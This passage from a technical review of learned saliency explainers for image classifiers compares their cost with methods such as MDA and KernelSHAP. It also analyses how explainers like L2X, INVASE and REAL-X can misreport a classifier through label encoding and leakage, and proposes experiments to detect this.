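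AHA also transfers between classifiers better than MDA when measured by MAS. On ViT-B/16, an AHA explainer trained for ViT-B/32 scored 11.5% lower than one trained for ViT-B/16, while MDA's rankings lost 32.4%. After three refinement steps, the transferred explainer reached 0.739 for insertion minus deletion, above the 0.715 of the unrefined explainer trained for ViT-B/16. With the same refinement, the latter scored 0.756 in a nearly identical test, which is the fairer comparison. A few refinement steps therefore provide most of the benefit of retraining, at least between two such similar networks.

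### Other explainers from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work trains the explanation together with the classifier. *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) first trains a classifier and computes SHAP maps for its training images, with 2,000 evaluations per map. It then adds a branch that learns to reproduce these maps and passes its internal features to a new final classifier. This improved the accuracy of all three networks tested, on images of 32 to 96 pixels per side. The maps are odd as explanations because their training targets describe the first classifier, while the answer comes from the new one, which also uses the added branch.

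*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) tries to avoid training an explainer for each classifier. It uses task arithmetic, which adds the difference between two networks' weights to a third network, to give an ordinary vision transformer the ability to explain its predictions. On ten target tasks, the resulting network's maps matched the reference maps better than those of a separate explainer trained with the same supervision, with three exceptions. The network also produces the prediction and the map in one forward pass, while a separate explainer needs two. The separate explainer beat a random map, which is a weak baseline, in 38 of 40 comparisons of faithfulness.

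*OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another. It trains its explainer on Shapley values computed at several grid resolutions. The importance of an area is the sum of the importance of its parts, so the same explainer can work on different grids. The theory requires scores that change smoothly as small areas are added or removed. The method was not designed for photographs and ordinary classifiers, which may not meet this condition closely enough.

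### How many maps repay the training

An explainer saves time only if someone needs enough maps. If training takes $T$, another method takes $t$ per map and the explainer takes $t_E$, the two have used the same total time after

$$M = \frac{T}{t - t_E}$$

maps. AHA took about 4.5 hours to train for ViT-B/16, or 16,200 seconds. Against MDA this gives $16{,}200 / (13.645 - 0.016) \approx 1{,}200$ maps. FastSHAP took 146 minutes to train on Imagenette.

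| Explainer | Compared with | Seconds saved per map | Maps to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | KernelSHAP | 65.4 | 134 |
| FastSHAP | Integrated Gradients | 0.053 | 166,000 |
| FastSHAP | Grad-CAM | 0.016 | 560,000 |
| AHA | MDA | 13.6 | 1,200 |
| AHA | TIS | 1.15 | 14,000 |
| AHA | ViT-CX | 0.84 | 19,000 |
| AHA | Integrated Gradients | 0.235 | 69,000 |
| AHA | Grad-CAM | none | never |

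These break-even counts are based on elapsed time. AHA's training used four graphics cards, but its maps were timed on one, so counting card-hours instead multiplies its figures by about four, to 4,800 maps against MDA and 56,000 against TIS. Halving the number of steps in each training curve reduces the training to about 2 hours, with a small loss of quality, and roughly halves the counts. Refinement raises the counts. With three steps per image, AHA needs 26,000 maps to overtake TIS and never overtakes Integrated Gradients.

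Replacing KernelSHAP with FastSHAP can save time even for a few hundred images. Compared with the faster removal methods, a trained explainer saves time on larger workloads, such as a collection the size of the ImageNet validation set or a service that produces maps continuously. Speed is hardly ever a reason to train an explainer instead of using gradients, so its maps must be better to justify the training.

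## How a learned explainer can misreport the classifier

An explainer is a trained network, so it can learn to recognise objects by itself. It may then encode the class in its choice of pixels, or outline an object that the classifier does not use. In both cases the map can look convincing and score well on common tests.

### A digit classified from one pixel

L2X and INVASE train two networks together. The selector receives the whole image and chooses a set of pixels $S$ to keep. The predictor receives the image with all other pixels blanked out and outputs class probabilities. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

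$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S) - \lambda\,|S|\big],$$

where $q(y \mid x_S)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to class $y$ and $\lambda$ is a price for each pixel kept. L2X fixes the number of pixels in advance instead of charging for them. The class $y$ can be the true label or the output of a classifier that someone wants to explain. The idea is that if a few pixels are enough for an accurate prediction, they must be the important ones.

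In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. With one pixel per image, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all 784 pixels. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had already classified the digit, and the predictor inferred the class from the position of the selected pixel. Conveying the class through the choice of pixels rather than their contents is called encoding.

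They also prove that the training objective favours encoding. If the image determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the objective penalises each extra pixel kept, then the best possible pair of networks keeps at most one pixel per image. The selector can assign each class its own pixel, so the predictor needs only one pixel to always be right, and keeping more only increases the penalty. If the class is uncertain, different selections can encode different sets of class probabilities.

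Larger images make this easier because they allow more possible selections, and choosing one of $N$ selections conveys up to $\log_2 N$ bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, and identifying one of 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 10.0.

| What the selector keeps | Possible selections | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of 784 pixels | 784 | 9.6 |
| One of 50,176 pixels | 50,176 | 15.6 |
| One cell of a 7 by 7 grid | 49 | 5.6 |
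| Two cells of a 7 by 7 grid | 1,176 | 10.2 |

A 224 by 224 image has 50 pixels for every ImageNet class, so the position of a single pixel could encode the class and its probability in 50 steps. A coarse grid does little to prevent this, since the positions of two cells are enough to identify the class.

### Joint training and frozen classifiers

This kind of encoding requires a predictor that learns from the selector's own masks. L2X and INVASE are vulnerable to it because they train the selector and the predictor together. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network trained to output the coefficients of a linear model for each image, instead of a selection, could also encode the class in those coefficients.

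The explainers of Dabkowski and Gal, Stalder and colleagues, and Schinagl and colleagues instead train against a frozen classifier. Because the classifier doesn't change, it cannot learn a new code from the explainer, such as a pixel in the fifth row standing for "beagle". But it may already respond predictably to some masks. If it gives a high balloon score to any oval window on a plain background, an explainer that recognises balloons can raise the score by cutting an oval window, whatever the window shows. Freezing the classifier doesn't prevent adversarial masks either.

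Żołna and colleagues also train both networks, but they train the explainer to make the classifier fail on what remains of the image. Revealing the class through the shape of the removed area therefore doesn't help the explainer meet its training objective.

### Features that decide which other features matter

Joint training can also hide a feature that the prediction depends on. Suppose a bird classifier relies on the beak if the image contains water and on the legs if it doesn't. A selector can keep the beak in water scenes and the legs in all others. The predictor can then use the body part it receives to choose the right rule, so the map never shows the water, even though the water influences every prediction.

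Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favors leaving out such features when different cases use different sets of other features. They tested this on artificial data with eleven random numbers per example, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others determine the class. The eleventh number matters in every case, but L2X selected it only 24% to 62% of the time and INVASE 38% to 47%.

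*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends the proof to any feature that matters only through the range it falls in. A selector can leave out the eleventh number whenever it is negative, because the predictor can then treat its absence as a sign that it was negative. In general, some pair of networks does better on the training objective by hiding the feature at least as often as it falls in its most common range, which here is half the time. Training is not guaranteed to find such a pair, but in the paper's own runs INVASE selected the number in only about 51% of cases. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the relevant features, and correcting this one error would have raised that share to at least 99.8%.

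### REAL-X and EVAL-X

*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes to train the predictor on random selections instead of the selector's. Each pixel stays with probability 1/2, independently of the image, and the predictor learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log q(y \mid x_R)\big],$$

where $R$ is the random set of pixels kept. The position of a pixel in $R$ carries no information about the class, so the predictor has no code to learn. With perfect training, $q(y \mid x_R)$ equals the true probability of the class given the values of those pixels. REAL-X trains a selector against such a predictor. EVAL-X uses a separately trained one to grade the selections of any method.

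The table gives the results on the digits. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimiser as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X does about as well as guessing when it predicts from L2X's selections. REAL-X still loses 7 points when EVAL-X replaces its own predictor, even though both networks were trained in the same way, so its selector may have adapted to peculiarities of that predictor.

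The chest X-ray experiment used 5,600 images, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was right for 75.0% of the test images, but EVAL-X was right for only 54.0% when given the same selections. For BASE-X, the figures were 74.3% and 51.7%. With 300 test images, neither EVAL-X score is clearly above chance. Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X did better and that its selections lay around the margins of the heart, which doctors examine for this diagnosis. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected parts were enough to make the diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

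REAL-X has an advantage on EVAL-X because its predictor learned from the same kind of random masks. The radiologists' ranking doesn't have this problem, but it measures how useful a map is to a doctor, not whether the map shows what the network used, so a faithful map of a network that relied on a letter printed in the corner of the image would have come last.

ROAR, which retrains a network on the altered images, can miss encoding because the new network can learn the code too. If a test keeps only the single pixel L2X selects and retrains on the result, the new network can also reach about 96% accuracy. If the test removes that pixel instead, accuracy stays high because the position of the gap reveals the class. The map then scores badly for a reason unrelated to the pixel's value. A more direct check is to apply the mask chosen for one image to an image of another class. If the predictor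 still outputs the first image's class, the positions of the selected pixels must have conveyed it.

A good EVAL-X score doesn't prove that a selection is faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed explanations for film reviews by choosing words strongly associated with the predicted label, using nothing else from the prediction model. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, above the level that was supposed to reveal encoding. EVAL-X measures whether the selected content predicts the class, and words typical of a class predict it whether or not the model relied on them. An image explainer that recognises a dog and selects a typical part of it could score well for the same reason.

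### Scattered pixels and connected regions

Training on independently masked pixels is poor preparation for the regions that saliency maps usually mark. In a 224 by 224 image, keeping each pixel with probability 1/2 leaves 25,088 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 112, so almost every training image shows between 49% and 51% of its pixels. A map that keeps 10% of the image is 179 standard deviations below that average.

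The arrangement of the hidden pixels is also wrong. The chance that a given 8 by 8 block is completely hidden is $2^{-64}$, about one in 18 billion billion, so the predictor almost never sees an image with a whole region missing. It mostly learns to classify complete scenes with scattered pixels removed. An image that shows only one connected patch is therefore out of distribution again. The predictor may then undervalue a small region that would be sufficient, and a selector trained against it would learn to spread its pixels over the image.

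In theory this doesn't matter, because every set of pixels has some chance of occurring in training and a perfectly trained predictor would be right for all of them. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against separate models trained for individual sets of features and found similar results, but a large image has too many sets to check them all this way. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X's predictions quickly got worse as they raised the penalty per selected feature. They suspect the predictor was poorly trained for such sparse selections.

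Using patches solves only part of the problem. On a 14 by 14 grid, random masks keep 98 of 196 patches on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so a selection of 20 patches is 11 standard deviations below that average. The theory allows any distribution of masks that gives every set some probability. For images, it would be better to draw the share of patches to keep at random between 0% and 100%, and to remove connected blocks as well as scattered patches.

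### Maps that leave out the opposing evidence

Even with a perfect predictor, a map for one class can give a false impression of how likely that class is. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines methods that compute a different map for each class, including LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and FastSHAP. It proves that the top-ranked pixels in the true class's map can predict that class better than the whole image does. This can happen when the map gives low ranks to all the pixels that support other classes.

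For example, a classifier might choose between "cat" and "dog" by adding up evidence as log-odds. One part of a photograph contributes $+2$ towards "cat", another contributes $-1.8$, and the rest contributes nothing. The whole image has log-odds of 0.2, or a 55% probability of "cat". A map for "cat" ranks the first part highest, and with only that part visible the probability is 88%. The map correctly shows what supports "cat", but someone who looks only at the highlighted part will greatly overestimate the classifier's confidence.

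Jethani and colleagues also prove that using the predicted class instead of the true one prevents the method from revealing the true label on average. But the map can still exaggerate the predicted class for individual images. In their example, a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%. A doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of the clinical notes may miss findings that point toward survival and would also affect treatment.

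Their alternative is to rank features by how closely the visible part reproduces the probabilities of all classes. The best ranking minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\big),$$

averaged over all sizes of the top-ranked set $S$. In the cat-and-dog example, the divergence is 0 with both parts visible and 0.34 with only the evidence for "cat". With neither part visible, the probability is 50% and the divergence is just 0.005. By this measure an empty selection is much better than showing the evidence for "cat" alone. Its impression of the classifier's confidence is nearly right, but it gives no sign that the image contains strong evidence on both sides.

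### A formal definition of leakage

That empty selection conveys something about the pixels it hides. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define this problem exactly. A selector has no label leakage if knowing that it chose the set $S$ adds nothing to what the visible values already say about the class:

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S).$$

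Feature leakage occurs when the choice of $S$ gives information about the values of the hidden pixels beyond what the values inside $S$ give. A selector provably has neither kind of leakage if and only if its probability of choosing $S$ depends only on the values inside $S$.

Their example has two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the sum of the two.

| Image | Label | Kept | What the predictor receives |
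|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | Pixel 1 | (1, blank) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | Pixel 2 | (blank, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | Pixel 2 | (blank, 0) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | Nothing | (blank, blank) |

Each input in the last column corresponds to only one label, so a predictor trained jointly with the selector is always right, even though the selector keeps only 0.75 pixels on average. Without leakage, a visible 1 in the first position would leave labels 1 and 2 equally likely.

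Oosterhuis and colleagues then tested existing methods on a problem with ten binary inputs, small enough to compute the best accuracy that any selector without leakage could reach. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all exceeded it. The two-pixel example shows how this can happen even with REAL-X, whose predictor never learns from the selector's masks. Suppose the predictor outputs the average label given what it sees, which is 1 if it sees nothing. The selector can keep neither pixel when the two differ and both when they are equal. Every prediction is then exact with an average of one pixel kept, whereas a selector without leakage would always need both. This works without the predictor learning a code, because the selector checks the whole image first and hides the pixels whenever the average label is correct.

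This selector also reproduces the correct label every time, so measuring how closely the prediction from the visible part matches the full prediction would reveal no fault in it. The 2023 proposal and the 2024 definition can therefore conflict, and indeed *Don't be fooled* gives REAL-X as an example of the kind of method it recommends.

To avoid leakage entirely, Oosterhuis and colleagues introduce SUWR, which reveals an image step by step. It chooses what to reveal next, or whether to stop, using only what it has already revealed. In a test on small pictures of clothing, it correctly classified a pair of trousers from two patches of 3 by 3 pixels. No other pixels influenced the choice of patches or the prediction, so the explanation is complete. However, SUWR has to choose its first patch before any of the image is revealed, and it explains its own predictions, not those of an existing classifier.

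This definition is so strict that almost any saliency map cut down to its top pixels has feature leakage. To mark the dog in a photograph, a method has to look at the whole photograph, and it would mark a different place if the pixels elsewhere changed. The leakage is serious if readers assume that the prediction used only the visible pixels. It matters less if they understand that the map describes a classifier that used the whole image.

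### Random replacement values

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but make removed features harder to recognise. Like other masking methods, their method, Hide&Seek, blends each feature with a fill, but the fill is that feature's value in a randomly chosen training example. With zero as the fill, the predictor only has to learn what a zero means, whereas with random values it has to learn which features are random. On the artificial data with eleven numbers, Hide&Seek identified the deciding number in nearly all cases, even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. Training and explaining took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE, partly because Hide&Seek's networks were much smaller.

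The argument that leakage is impossible requires the replacement values to come from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones, so that the predictor's input looks exactly like ordinary data. Hide&Seek instead draws each value separately, because that distribution is hard to model. In a photograph, this would fill a removed region with coloured static, which a jointly trained predictor could easily learn to recognise.

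The argument also treats the selected set as fixed in advance. The two-pixel selector that keeps both pixels when they are equal and neither when they differ changes how often the predictor receives each image, even with perfect replacement values. The image (1, 1) should reach the predictor 1/4 of the time, but it arrives unchanged 1/4 of the time and as a random replacement another 1/8 of the time, for a total of 3/8. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, which conflicts with the 2024 result unless leakage means only a code that the predictor has learned to decode.

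Their image experiment used handwritten 3s and 8s. Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left arcs, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks. This result is sensible, but the experiment covered only two classes of small images with mostly black backgrounds and didn't measure leakage.

### Explainers that recognise objects on their own

Even with a frozen classifier and a fixed way of removing pixels, an explainer can misreport the classifier by relying on its own knowledge of objects. Many explainers start from a network that was trained to recognise images, and some receive the true labels during training. Stalder and colleagues defend their use of true labels partly because using the classifier's predictions would require a threshold for deciding which classes count as present. They accept that predictions may be better if the classifier often predicts objects that are not there.

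The main argument for learned explainers is that their training signal passes through the classifier. If a classifier recognises sheep by the grass, it gives a low score to an image masked to show only the sheep, and training pushes the explainer to include the grass in its mask. An explainer therefore can't just outline objects when the classifier consistently uses something else.

However, training minimises an average, and in most photographs the object is the best evidence. Suppose a classifier uses the object in 95% of photographs and the background in the other 5%. An explainer that always outlines the object might have an insertion score of 0.6 on the first group and 0.1 on the second. Its average would be 0.575, only 0.025 below that of an explainer that scored 0.6 on both groups. The insertion scores of AHA and TIS on ViT-B/16 differ by about as much. The failure could therefore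 be easy to miss in a benchmark average, although these 5% of photographs may be the ones someone wants explained.

### The white-circle test

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on a classifier with a planted shortcut. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for one epoch after adding a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses. They chose this class because the classifier was normally poor at it. After fine-tuning, it correctly classified every sunglasses image that contained the circle.

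They then used an explainer trained on the original classifier to explain the changed one. The map highlighted general features of the class and missed the circle. Refining the explainer on the image for up to five steps, using the changed classifier, gradually moved the map to the circle. They present this as evidence that refinement can reveal a shortcut the explainer has never encountered.

The initial failure was unavoidable because, without refinement, AHA's explainer receives only the image and a class, so its map doesn't change when the classifier's weights do. If someone updates the classifier but keeps the old explainer, the maps will give no sign that they are out of date. The same is true of Dabkowski and Gal's explainer. Explainers that take the classifier's internal features as input at least receive the current features, but they learned to interpret the old ones.

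Refinement finds the circle mainly by optimising on a single image with the classifier's gradients, so it doesn't show whether an explainer trained on the changed classifier from the start would find the circle in one forward pass. Only about one training image in a thousand contains the circle, so missing it would barely affect the average loss. The evidence is also limited to example maps for one class, with no measurement of how much of the map falls on the circle. A useful control would be to refine the explainer against the original classifier on the same images. If the map moved to the circle there too, the shortcut could not be the reason.

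### Telling the two cases apart

A map that outlines the object may correctly reflect the classifier, or it may reflect the explainer's own knowledge, and a reader cannot tell which by looking at it. The table lists four experiments whose results differ between the two cases.

| Experiment | If the map reflects the classifier | If the explainer only finds objects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the marked object and run the classifier again | The score falls | The score may hardly change |
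| Refine the map for a few steps on the current classifier | The map changes little | The map may move to other evidence |
| Train explainers for two classifiers, one with a planted cue | Only one explainer marks the cue | Both mark the object |
| Train an explainer for a classifier with random weights | The map no longer outlines objects | The map still outlines objects |

Removing the object takes only a few forward passes, so it is practical for every map that matters. The result depends on what fills the removed region, and a drop in the score shows that the object contributed but doesn't rule out other contributions. In AHA, three refinement steps took about half a second per image, which is fast enough to check a random sample whenever the classifier changes. But refinement can also introduce adversarial patterns, so a map that changes during refinement still needs the removal test.

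The other two experiments test the method as a whole rather than one map, and they require training new explainers, which takes hours. Birchfield's white-square experiment is a good model for the planted-cue test because it includes a classifier trained without the cue. His saliency maps differed sharply between the two networks. A learned explainer should show a similar contrast in a single forward pass, without refinement, before anyone relies on it to find shortcuts.
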